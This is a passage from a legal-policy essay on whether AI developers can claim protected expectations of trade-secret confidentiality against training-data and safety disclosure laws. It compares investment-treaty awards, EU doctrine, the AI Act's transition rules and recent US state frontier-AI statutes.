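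This helps xAI very little, since California had given it no assurance. Brown also limits his theory to administrative agencies, and a legislature passed AB 2013. The theory fits the Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026 much better, because they contradicted the department's written opinions on remote access. Brown thinks an expectation can be legitimate even if the agency had no legal power to fulfill it, so the department could not defend itself just by saying that its old opinions were wrong.

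Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha developed their account for a very different group, people in rich countries who expect to go on emitting greenhouse gases. In 2000, emissions in those countries averaged 11.4 tons of carbon dioxide per person. *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (Meyer and Sanklecha 2011) considers limits under which a fair share would be between 0.6 and 2 tons. Meyer and Sanklecha still think that these people can be justified in expecting their emissions to continue if they are right about how things are now and have no good reason to expect radical change in the period they are planning for. The expectation is easier to justify if the rules have been in place for a long time.

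Their second condition is the closest idea in moral philosophy to Hattingh's argument about a young regulatory regime. A developer in 2023 was right that California had no training-data law, but it had no long-standing AI rules to rely on and good reason to expect much to change soon. So on this account, a commuter with a petrol car may have a sounder expectation than an AI developer, even though the commuter's emissions are unjustly high. xAI would reply that its expectation concerned trade secrets, where the rules are long-standing.

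Even meeting both conditions would not entitle xAI to payment. Meyer and Sanklecha hold that a legitimate state may enforce a legitimate new law against people whose expectations were justified until then. Their account also concerns people who have chosen careers, homes and families around the existing rules, and a company does not have a life of that kind. *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* applies the idea to owners of coal, oil and gas that must stay in the ground, including companies, so not everyone sees this as an obstacle.

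Fergus Green doubts that the concept of legitimate expectations is much use, as the title of his article *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations* (2020) suggests. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?* (2019), he examines theories based on property, efficiency, legitimate expectations and justice. He finds that they tend towards extremes, in which the state either protects existing interests completely or leaves people to bear all their losses. He proposes that governments weigh people's wellbeing and the fairness of the change, and usually give people the time and means to adapt.

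Green's main example is the coal industry, where a miner may need years and retraining to find other work. AB 2013 did not require xAI to close anything, and the fifteen months before the duty began were enough to collect records and write a summary. A developer with few staff and a single product would need more help, yet the law gives every company the same deadline.

*Ex Ante/Ex Post* is more sympathetic to risk-takers and argues that society should sometimes rescue people from choices that turned out badly. It still concludes that most changes in the law do not present a compelling case for a rescue.

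### Early companies and later rivals

Relief may burden new competitors as well as taxpayers. If California exempted old models, developers that arrived later would have to meet a duty that established ones had avoided. Kaplow notes that an exemption can leave an existing company better off than it was before the rule. For example, if a state bans a product but lets current manufacturers continue making it, they face no new competitors.

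A disclosure law could have a similar effect, because an exempt developer would keep its own sources secret while reading about everyone else's. In the invented example, the secret project might then return more than 150, and the developer would have a reason to lobby for the strictest rule, as long as it came with an exemption.

xAI is in an unusual position here because it entered the market after OpenAI. An exemption for everything released before AB 2013 would have covered Grok-1 and Grok-2, but it would have protected far more of OpenAI's work. If California had instead started the clock in January 2023, OpenAI's first ChatGPT model would have escaped and every version of Grok would not.

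Early investors can reply that equal duties are not always fair, because they took the greater risk, while later entrants could learn from their mistakes and choose their data knowing the rule. That is true, but early investors also had time to sell models without the duty and stood to earn more if the rule never came. It would be odd to reward them for taking a risk and also remove the risk.

If a developer deserves relief, cash is probably fairer to its rivals than an exemption. Kaplow generally ranks compensation above grandfathering, and grandfathering above delay, because the new rule still applies to everybody after a payment. A developer that received money for a lost secret would publish the same kind of summary as its competitors. But someone would have to price the secret, and a rich company could spend the money on finding another. A start-up founded in 2026 would get no such payment,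 but it would have a weaker complaint because it could read the law before buying any data.

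## How investment treaties and European law treat the same question

xAI has to argue under the American Constitution, but a foreign company that loses money because of a new rule can sometimes sue the state before international arbitrators. Arbitrators have heard such claims from a parking company in post-Soviet Lithuania and from solar investors in Spain, all of whom invested while the rules were new or changing. The European Union's courts have their own test for these complaints, and its legislators wrote an answer for older AI models into the AI Act.

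### Fair and equitable treatment

In an investment treaty, each state promises certain treatment to investors from the other states and lets them take disputes to a panel, usually of three arbitrators. One standard promise is "fair and equitable treatment". The phrase is vague, and arbitrators often apply it by asking whether the state upset a legitimate expectation that the investor had relied on.

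A claim of this kind can succeed where an American takings claim would fail, because the investor does not have to show that the state took property. Investors usually find it harder to win under the treaties' separate rule against expropriation without compensation. But treaties protect only foreign investors, so xAI, an American company, cannot use one against California. Arbitrators also do not have to follow earlier awards, and they have disagreed on some points for years.

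### Investors who had no promise

The Norwegian company Parkerings invested in Lithuania while the country was replacing much of its legal system. At the end of 1999, a consortium that included its Lithuanian subsidiary signed a contract with the city of Vilnius to build car parks and collect parking fees and clamping charges. During 2000, the national authorities changed the rules on local fees, clamping and the powers of cities, which cost the consortium a large part of its income. The city ended the contract in January 2004, after more than a year of failed renegotiation.

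According to *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2011), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the arbitrators rejected all four of the company's claims in 2007. Lithuania had made no promise to keep its laws stable. The contract had no stabilisation clause to protect the investor against later legal changes, and it relieved the city of responsibility for what the national government did. The arbitrators considered an expectation legitimate if the state made an explicit promise or gave an implicit assurance that the investor took into account. If the state did neither, legitimacy depends on the circumstances. Lithuania was moving from Soviet republic to EU candidate, so changes in its laws, "far from being unpredictable, were in fact to be regarded as likely".

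This finding is the closest parallel in treaty law to Hattingh's argument that nobody could assume freedom from rules while the AI regime was at an early stage. It goes further than that argument, because the arbitrators thought change was likely and not just possible. They could say so because Lithuania was visibly rewriting its laws, whereas California in early 2023 was not. California's trade-secret statute was decades old, and only the rules specific to AI were missing.

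*Parkerings* supports California more strongly on what an investor must find out for itself. The city did not show the company a memo in which a law firm doubted that the fee arrangement was legal. The arbitrators thought this objectionable but not a breach of the treaty, partly because Parkerings had not shown that the city knew anything other legal experts could not have discovered. By that standard, a developer in June 2023 would have had to take account of the European Parliament's public vote on training-data summaries, even if nobody at the company had noticed it.

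The arbitrators also said that Parkerings could have asked for a stabilisation clause. xAI had no contract with California, so it had no chance to bargain for such a clause. That makes it harder to blame xAI for lacking protection, but xAI still has no promise from California to rely on.

Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, sued the United States under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of the time, after California banned MTBE from its petrol. MTBE, an additive made with methanol, had leaked from underground tanks into the state's groundwater. According to *Case Summary* (Hall, 2013), Methanex claimed $970 million over the 1999 executive order and 2000 regulations that imposed the ban. It alleged that the ban's real aim was to help American ethanol producers, one of which had given money to the governor's campaign.

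The arbitrators in *Methanex v. United States* rejected the claim in 2005. They held that a rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process and without discrimination, is not an expropriation unless the government had given the investor specific commitments not to regulate in that way. Methanex had no such commitments, and it had entered a market in which, the arbitrators wrote, it was "widely known, if not notorious" that American authorities kept chemicals under review and often banned them. The demand for MTBE had come from environmental regulation, and Methanex employed its own lobbyists.

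The requirement of a specific commitment would work against xAI no matter how new its industry is. The remark about chemicals helps California less, because in 2023 states had no well-known practice of making software companies publish their data sources. The arbitrators also doubted that a company could claim for lost market share or goodwill alone. That would be a problem for xAI if it complained only of losing its lead over rivals, but investment treaties often list intellectual property as protected.

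Uruguay's rules on cigarettes were new in a different sense, because few countries had tried anything like them. In 2008 it allowed only one variety of each cigarette brand, and in 2009 it required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the packet instead of 50. Philip Morris had to withdraw seven of its thirteen products. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018) reports that the company lost in 2016 and had to pay the arbitration costs and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses. (Philip Morris had done better in Massachusetts in 2002, but there the state wanted its recipes.)

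Uruguay had made no commitment to Philip Morris. Given the worldwide concern about smoking, the arbitrators wrote, "the expectation could only have been of progressively more stringent regulation". They also rejected the complaint that the rules had no precedent, because in their view the treaty let a state be the first to adopt a rule as long as it was rational and did not discriminate. This reasoning counters one of xAI's better points, that no state had ever required anything like AB 2013. On the arbitrators' view, a rule is not unfair just because it is unprecedented, even though that may make it hard to foresee.

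Philip Morris had argued that registering its trademarks gave it a right to use them. The arbitrators held that registration gives an owner only the right to stop others from using a mark. California could similarly argue that trade-secret law only lets a company sue someone who steals its secrets. The comparison is imperfect because Philip Morris still owned its trademarks after the new rules, whereas a company loses a trade secret once it is published.

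Tobacco is also an easy case for a regulator. Uruguay had the support of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and IISD doubts that arbitrators would give a state as much freedom where the science is less settled. There is far less evidence that training-data summaries help consumers than that cigarettes kill. Even in Uruguay's case, one of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, found the rule of one variety per brand arbitrary.

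### Why some solar investors won

Spain wanted investors to build solar plants quickly. A 2007 decree guaranteed them a favourable price for their electricity. Photovoltaic plants would receive that price for 25 years and 80 per cent of it afterwards. A second decree followed in 2008. But Spain's electricity system was running a deficit, and the government trimmed the scheme in 2010 and abolished it in 2013. Dozens of investors sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy.

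| | *Charanne v. Spain* | *Eiser v. Spain* |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Shares in a company with 34 photovoltaic plants, bought in 2009 | Three plants that use the sun's heat to generate electricity |
| Changes challenged | Shorter period of support, fewer eligible hours and a grid charge (2010) | Abolition of the scheme and a new formula for existing plants (2013–14) |
| Effect | By the investors' account, profitability fell from 9.41 to 8.48 per cent at some plants and from 7.36 to 6.72 per cent at others | Expected revenue at one plant fell by 66 per cent |
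| Result | Spain won in 2016 | Eiser won about €128 million in 2017, lost it in 2020 and won €262 million in 2025 |

The *Charanne* arbitrators found that Spain had made no specific commitment. Its promotional material for the scheme, such as "The Sun Can Be Yours", advertised high returns but did not guarantee that the price would last. Spain's Supreme Court had also ruled in 2005 and 2006 that the government could change such payments, and a careful investor would have found those rulings before buying in 2009. Feria-Tinta (2016) reports in *Where Does the First Investor-State Arbitration Award in the Spanish Renewables Cases* that the arbitrators also rejected the expropriation claim. But they accepted that an investor can always expect a state not to change the rules unreasonably or disproportionately, for instance by suddenly removing a scheme's essential features.

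The arbitrators in *Eiser* thought Spain had done that. They agreed that the price was not fixed for ever, and quoted one of the investors' executives, who had expected the regulator to "tinker a little bit with the returns". But Spain had replaced the scheme with one built on different principles and applied it to existing plants. According to the law firm CMS's *Drastic changes in renewable energy laws trigger damages award*, the new formula treated investors as if they should have designed their plants differently years earlier.

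A review committee annulled the 2017 award because one arbitrator had failed to make a disclosure that bore on his impartiality, according to IISD's *ICSID annulment committee annuls Eiser v. Spain Award for improper constitution* (2020). Eiser filed again, and a new, divided panel awarded it more than twice as much, according to Mealey's *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission* (2025). Eiser's lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton, say in *Debevoise Represents Eiser Infrastructure in Major ICSID Victory* (2025) that the majority found Spain's conduct disproportionate and contrary to investors' legitimate expectations.

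Spain's solar scheme was only a few years old when these investors relied on it, so newness alone does not rule out an expectation. Some of them probably won because Spain had set out to attract their money. In another case, *9REN v. Spain*, arbitrators found that the 2007 decree addressed an identifiable group of prospective investors, that its purpose was "inducing investments", and that it worked, according to IISD. They concluded that the decree created an expectation of stability even though it was a general law. NextEra, an American company that won more than €290 million, said it also had written assurances from the government, according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*.

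Biggs argues in *The Scope of Investors' Legitimate Expectations Under the FET Standard* for a general rule that a state should have to pay for breaking a clear commitment it made to attract investment, if an investor reasonably relied on it. The rule would cover even commitments made in legislation. Biggs compares it to estoppel, the legal principle that stops people from going back on a statement after someone else has acted on it.

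Inducement does not explain everything, because the *Charanne* investors had relied on the same decrees and lost. They lost partly because they challenged much milder cuts. The arbitrators also disagreed about what a state can promise by decree, so an investor's chances seem to have depended partly on who heard the case. One member of the *Charanne* panel, whom Soriano Llobera and Garcia Cueto identify as Guido Santiago Tawil, dissented. CMS's *Solar investors lose out in Spanish Energy Charter Treaty decision* summarises his opinion that the scheme aimed to stimulate investment by a limited number of qualifying investors, who could therefore assume that the price would stay. The majority replied that a general rule does not become a personal commitment just because few people qualify for it.

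The treaty's wording also matters. The Takings Clause does not mention stability, but the Energy Charter Treaty requires states to create "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions" for investors, and the *Eiser* arbitrators relied on that sentence.

### Treaty claims against AI rules

No published award seems to address a state's regulation of AI yet. This is unsurprising because most AI laws date from 2024 or later, and Philip Morris waited more than six years for its result and Eiser about four for its first one. Some developers would also struggle to find a treaty to sue under. The United States has no investment treaty with the European Union as a whole, though it has older ones with several eastern member states. The agreement that replaced NAFTA no longer lets Canadian companies bring new claims like Methanex's against the United States.

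If a foreign developer could challenge a law like AB 2013, it would probably lose for the same reasons Philip Morris did. It would have no assurance from the state, and it could keep selling its product. Its best argument would be about older models. In *Eiser*, Spain judged existing plants by standards that nobody could have known when they were built. A disclosure law that covers released models similarly applies a new requirement to data that developers have already chosen. But describing a dataset costs most developers very little, whereas Eiser lost nearly all the value of its investment.

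A government that had encouraged AI companies to invest would face more legal risk. For example, a country might exempt AI training from its copyright law, advertise the exemption to foreign developers, and repeal it after they had built data centres there. Those developers would resemble Spain's solar investors much more than xAI does, even if the exemption was only two years old.

### The prudent trader in European law

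The protection of legitimate expectations is also a general principle of EU law. It binds the Union's own institutions and the member states when they carry out Union law, and it protects domestic companies as well as foreign ones. A company can rely on it if the authorities encouraged a reasonable expectation, but not if a "prudent and circumspect economic operator" could have foreseen the change. A company also cannot expect a situation to continue if the authorities have discretion to alter it.

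The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this test to a young, subsidised industry in *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009). From 2005 Plantanol sold German cities and a Frankfurt bus company a fuel blend of rapeseed oil and ordinary diesel. German law exempted biofuels from energy tax until the end of 2009, and in the summer of 2006 a new statute confirmed that date. On 18 December 2006 another law ended the exemption for blends like Plantanol's, effective two weeks later. Plantanol suspended its business in July 2007.

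The judges held that a state may withdraw a tax exemption before its announced end date, even without exceptional circumstances. But they left it to the German court to decide whether Plantanol could have foreseen the withdrawal, and pointed to evidence on both sides. German law had always required officials to check whether the exemption was too generous. The governing parties had announced in November 2005 that they would replace the exemption with a quota, and published a draft law in April 2006. On the other hand, the legislature had confirmed the 2009 end date after both warnings. Plantanol also said that its own customs office did not know in January 2007 what the new law contained, and that the new tax forms did not appear until mid-March.

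By this standard xAI would struggle at the first step, because California never encouraged it to expect secrecy. If it got past that step, the question of foresight would be closer, because xAI had no sign of a Californian training-data bill in April 2023, whereas Plantanol had more than a year's warning of the measure that hurt it. However, the judges asked only whether a prudent company could have foreseen the possibility of withdrawal, which is the easiest kind of foreseeability for a government to prove.

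European law also does not treat a legislature's long silence as consent. Estates Gazette reports a British case, decided under the EU test, in which renewable-energy companies had lost a tax exemption. The court held that a change does not breach a legitimate expectation merely because it follows a long period without change. An AI developer could not use that test to argue that a state had waited too long to regulate.

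### How the AI Act treats older models

When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, legislators used Article 111 to set out how the law applies to existing products, rather than leaving developers to argue about their expectations in court. The treatment depends on the product, and the table shows the rules as enacted. "High-risk" systems include those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess credit, and safety components in products such as machinery.

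| Existing product | Treatment |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems released before 2 August 2026 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Components of the EU's large border, visa and criminal-records databases, released before 2 August 2027 | Must comply by the end of 2030 |

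The exemption for most high-risk systems is very close to what Shavell recommends, because it ends when a company redesigns the product anyway. General-purpose models such as Grok get only extra time to comply. The difference makes some sense, because many of the high-risk duties concern how a company designs and tests a system, while a developer can describe a general-purpose model's training data without changing the model.

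The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and AB 2013 has a similar requirement. The Act reaches further back, because Article 111 sets no earliest release date, whereas AB 2013 covers only models released since January 2022. But the Act gives developers three years from its entry into force on 1 August 2024 to describe older models, compared with fifteen months in California. All four generations of Grok that xAI released up to July 2025 qualify for the longer period. The European Commission's template for the summaries also lets developers of older models omit information, with an explanation, if they cannot find it or if finding it would take disproportionate effort. AB 2013 had a similar concession until the legislature removed it.

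The European duty also affects the loss xAI can claim in California. If xAI has to publish a fact in Europe by August 2027, California's law at most forces it to disclose that fact about a year and a half early. The loss is permanent only for facts that AB 2013 requires and the AI Act does not. The number of such facts again depends on what "high-level" means. The Commission's template includes the names of large public datasets and a list of the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text, which may well be more than California requires. But the Act requires regulators to take account of trade secrets, so an unusual source that supplied little text might never appear in a European summary.

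### What a moved deadline tells developers

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in already regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. The amendment did not postpone the requirement to summarise training data, which had applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025.

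The delay is poor evidence that the duties will never arrive, because legislators could have repealed them and instead chose new dates. After *Plantanol*, a company also cannot treat a date in a statute as a guarantee, whether it marks the end of a benefit or the start of a burden. A prudent company should conclude that the duties will probably arrive, though on an uncertain timetable.

Postponement does strengthen companies' claim to the extra time. Suppose the EU decided in early 2027 to bring the high-risk duties forward to that summer. A company that had planned around December 2027 could point to the short notice and to an express date, confirmed after a long public debate. Similar facts counted in Plantanol's favour, though the judges did not say they were enough. If the EU kept moving the date, each new date would probably support a weaker claim, because companies would have more reason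 to think it might change again.

The delay may also enlarge the exemption for existing products. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it wanted the cut-off for existing high-risk systems to move with the start date of the duties. Under that approach, a company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it did not change the design. The company would have known about those requirements since 2024 and could hardly claim surprise, so its exemption would come from the legislature's choice of date rather than from any expectation it held when it invested.

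Companies that prepared for August 2026 have the opposite complaint. They spent money to meet a deadline that was postponed in the final week, while competitors that had bet on a delay saved theirs. *Plantanol* gives them little support, since they too relied on a date that legislators were openly considering changing. But if complying on time keeps costing more than waiting, fewer companies will prepare for the next deadline, and more will tell legislators that they are not ready.

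## How laws passed now shape what developers may expect later

Europe's postponed deadlines have influenced what companies expect of the next one, and American legislation from 2025 and 2026 will shape expectations in the same way. A judge deciding in 2032 what a developer could reasonably expect will look at these laws, their exemptions and how officials enforced them. A company founded in 2028 will have a substantial record of this kind to rely on, whereas xAI had almost none in 2023.

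A legislative record changes what developers can infer from the absence of a rule. In early 2023 California had no audit requirement for AI developers, probably because legislators had not yet considered one. By 2025 they had. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53, the state's law on safety disclosures, that would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The version Governor Newsom signed does not require audits. Developers can now infer that California considered requiring audits and decided against it, at least for now, which they could not have inferred in 2023. But the state has not promised to keep to that decision, and the failed proposal is also a sign that the idea may return.

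How a state enforces a law also affects what developers may expect. Suppose California's attorney general accepts broad summaries like OpenAI's under AB 2013 for ten years and then demands the name of every dataset. Developers could argue from long practice, as the tobacco companies did in Massachusetts.

After vetoing SB 1047, the earlier safety bill, in 2024, Newsom asked for advice on AI policy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies". Their example was the internet, but the point also applies to what developers expect of the law.

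### Hattingh's warning about redactions

In September 2025, four months before answering xAI, Hattingh criticised four frontier AI safety bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. Each would have made developers publish a document explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Each would also have let developers black out whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets.

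One objection was that the withheld parts might be the important ones. In Hattingh's example, a developer invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully withhold the whole test, so the public could not judge how well it works. Developers could also withhold information that only arguably counts as a secret, since nobody would check.

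Hattingh also objected that if the first AI laws always protect trade secrets, even when many lives are at stake, developers will come to expect this, and a court may later find the expectation reasonable. A state that wanted more disclosure might then have to compensate developers. Hattingh cited *Philip Morris* as precedent, since the companies won that case even though they had not been promised secrecy. Because AI law is still new, Hattingh argued, states can decide now which expectations to encourage.

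Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The second would have the developer send its redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redactions or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already let officials challenge companies' claims of secrecy.

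### What the states enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after Hattingh's article appeared. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July with a law that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as the first state requirement for independent audits of large AI developers.

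The California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly the same redaction clause. A developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, but it must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full text for five years. The clause appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the California law, and in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports the same conditions in Illinois.

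| Law | Who makes the redactions | What the state sees | How the state can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The published version, with no express right to the full one | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | The published version, though a new state office may require developers to send in their frameworks | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
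| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | An audit report that the developer has already redacted | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

New York moved away from Hattingh's advice. An earlier New York State Senate print of its bill would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended law has no such provision. California's SB 1047 would also have given the attorney general access, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but SB 53 does not. DLA Piper (2026) reports that in Illinois the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the state.

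The word "necessary" limits what developers can hide, and an attorney general could sue over excessive redactions on the ground that the published document does not comply. But the attorney general might have to decide whether to sue without knowing what the developer had hidden.

Congress may replace some state AI laws with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock considers the draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier AI safety, but thinks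 it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows the part that overrides state law.

### How much an exemption promises

The cases support Hattingh's fear less than *Philip Morris* alone suggests. A redaction clause is only a current rule, like the cap on pension liability that failed to protect the employer in *Concrete Pipe*.

A developer would also struggle to cite California's SB 53 as a reason to expect an exemption from AB 2013 or a later disclosure law. The clause in SB 53 covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with one section of the law, and SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. New York's law has a similar provision.

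Hattingh's argument gets stronger as more states copy the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a "de facto national compliance standard". If the laws stay in force for twenty years with the same exemption, developers will be able to point to a tradition of secrecy much closer to the one the tobacco companies had.

*Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-pricing case, supports a public-interest limit better than *Philip Morris* does. All the judges in *Stolfi* counted Oregon's old public-interest exception against the manufacturers. A similar exception in SB 53 could decide a case about AI in 2045. Including one would probably prevent a protected expectation, at least in the Ninth Circuit and while *Stolfi* stands, though leaving it out may not create one.

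An unqualified exemption may also limit a state less than it seems to. Suppose California narrows its exemption in 2030 and gives a year's notice. Developers would have their strongest claims over secrets they already had. Because they replace models every few months, many of those secrets would have lost their value by the time the change took effect. The exemption would matter most after an accident, when the state might want to publish what a developer knew without waiting a year.

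### The case for the exemptions

Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that there are strong reasons to protect them. A good safety test may be expensive to invent but cheap to copy. If a safety law makes developers publish their tests in full, some may spend less on inventing them.

Musser cautions that even a general account of how a developer collects data can help an attacker plant manipulated material online for the next model to train on. But the state laws also let developers redact information to protect cybersecurity and public safety, and Hattingh would keep those grounds for redaction. The security risk therefore does not justify an unlimited exemption for trade secrets.

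Exemptions also help keep a law out of court. SB 53 lets developers withhold every trade secret, so it takes none, and xAI's takings argument does not apply to it. AB 2013 has no such exemption, and California has spent most of a year defending it. A legislature that adopted Hattingh's public-interest limit would invite some of the same litigation, because the limit matters only when it forces a developer to publish a real secret. Part of the choice is whether to face a lawsuit now over a few secrets or a harder one later, once withholding them is an established practice.

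### Drafting choices and their effects

Legislators have options between publishing everything and exempting everything. Musser suggests several ways to reduce the risk of takings claims, and the simplest is not to promise secrecy. A company that gives an agency information under a law that allows later publication is in roughly Monsanto's position after 1978.

California has already come close to making such a promise. Under SB 53, large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and requires officials to limit access to people with "a specific need to know". If California published a summary it had already received, the developer would probably have a much better claim than xAI has.

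Requiring disclosure only to regulators avoids a takings claim now but gives developers a stronger expectation of confidentiality later. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further toward confidential disclosure than SB 53. It proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and publish summaries only of the part about safety and oversight. A legislature that wanted to keep more options open could state from the beginning when officials may publish a filing, for example after a serious accident.

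Musser's most important suggestion is a procedure for compensation, modelled on the arbitration in *Monsanto*. Musser argues that this would make a court less likely to strike down a whole disclosure law or second-guess the amount a company received. Developers would come to expect payment when they lose a secret, rather than expecting to keep it permanently.

The pesticide scheme is hard to copy exactly because it charged the rival that used the data. When a state publishes an AI developer's secret, every competitor can read it and none is the obvious one to charge, so taxpayers would probably pay. Developers might also claim more secrets if they expected compensation.

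Giving developers advance notice of a requirement weakens their claims about investments they make after the notice, without promising anyone secrecy. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits do not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that designs its safety procedures in 2027 can therefore plan for an audit. However, companies also rely on the delay itself, as Plantanol relied on the promised end date of its tax exemption.

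New York gives more open-ended notice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises the new state office to consider additional publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The redaction clause covers only documents published under the section that contains it, so it might not apply to those requirements. After 2026, a developer in New York will struggle to claim that it had no reason to expect more disclosure requirements. When e-cigarette makers made that complaint, the FDA pointed to a similar power to extend its rules. But developers cannot tell from such a broad power which rule to prepare for.

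Legislatures can also require regular reviews of a law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's main definitions each year, but it has no such duty for the redaction clause. From 2028, New York's office must include any recommended changes to the RAISE Act in an annual report, and these could cover redactions. A review of the whole law, like New York's, does more to stop developers from treating an exemption as permanent.

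ARI's proposed federal regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so nobody could reasonably count on its confidentiality rules applying to new filings after that. The risk is that developers might also expect the safety duties to end. According to Roll Call, the House draft sets a three-year limit only on its override of state law. Developers could rely on the override during that time but would have little reason to expect it to continue.

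Musser also recommends asking whether a law needs to require disclosure at all. A legislature could set a numerical standard for a model's performance and penalise developers that fail it, without making them publish how they meet it. That would avoid most trade-secret claims. However, someone would still have to test the models, and nobody has agreed on a good measure for many risks.

### Disclosure as the price of a licence

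Hattingh and Musser both suggest that states could make disclosure a condition of receiving a benefit, such as a licence or protection from liability. The main objection is based on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. On this view, if California could not take a developer's secret without paying, it should not be able to refuse a licence until the developer discloses the secret for free.

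Musser reports that scholars disagree about when companies can win takings claims over information they submit. Some think such a claim fails whenever the law never promised to keep the information secret, and they can cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto*. Others think it is unconstitutional to condition a licence on giving up property rights, and they can cite the Court's decision in *Horne*, the raisin growers' case.

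Much depends on what the state is licensing. If a model could help someone make a weapon, a licence to release it resembles a pesticide registration, and a requirement to explain the safety tests is closely related to the danger. A licence for every chatbot, created mainly to demand training data in return, would be more like *Horne*. Protection from liability is probably the safest benefit to offer, since developers have no right to it and can decline it. Hattingh cites a proposed federal law under which developers that wanted this protection could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

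New York has already enacted something like a licensing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every two years. For now, the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, which are unlikely to be valuable trade secrets. But the office decides what information the statement must contain, so it might try to ask for more. If it did, the unconstitutional-conditions objection would matter in practice.

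### Licensing models or barring their release

A ban on releasing a finished model could cost its developer much more than having to publish a summary, because the developer has already paid for the computing power, data and researchers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a system in which developers need approval to train or release dangerous models. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet. But they warn that money spent before training "could create the expectation of an entitlement", and they say the law should state clearly when any entitlement begins.

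Mark and Scher draw on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a professor claimed that due process entitled him to reasons and a hearing when a state university did not renew his one-year contract. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contract gave him no claim to a second year. Mark and Scher conclude that AI licences should lapse unless the developer renews them in time, since an indefinite licence would create an indefinite entitlement. They also want approval to start as early as when a model is being planned, before the developer has spent most of the money.

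Withdrawing a licence early is harder. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider whether uninsured drivers might have been at fault in an accident before suspending their licences for failing to post security. By analogy, a regulator might have to hold a hearing before withdrawing a model's licence. Mark and Scher expect courts to make an exception for emergencies, as they did when officials seized spoiled food.

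Mark and Scher note that even after a hearing, the Takings Clause may require the government to pay compensation when it restricts a model's release, but they leave that question outside their paper.

The cases on other industries suggest that a developer would usually lose, even though its loss would be larger than xAI's. A ban on release, unlike forced publication, does not reveal the developer's secrets. Courts have also been reluctant to make governments pay for stopping dangerous activities, as in Mugler and Allied-General. The developer's claim would be stronger if the danger were doubtful, or if regulators had approved the model before training and then barred it for a reason they already knew about. Prior approval would make the claim more like that of the Hawaiian marina's owner, who built with official consent.

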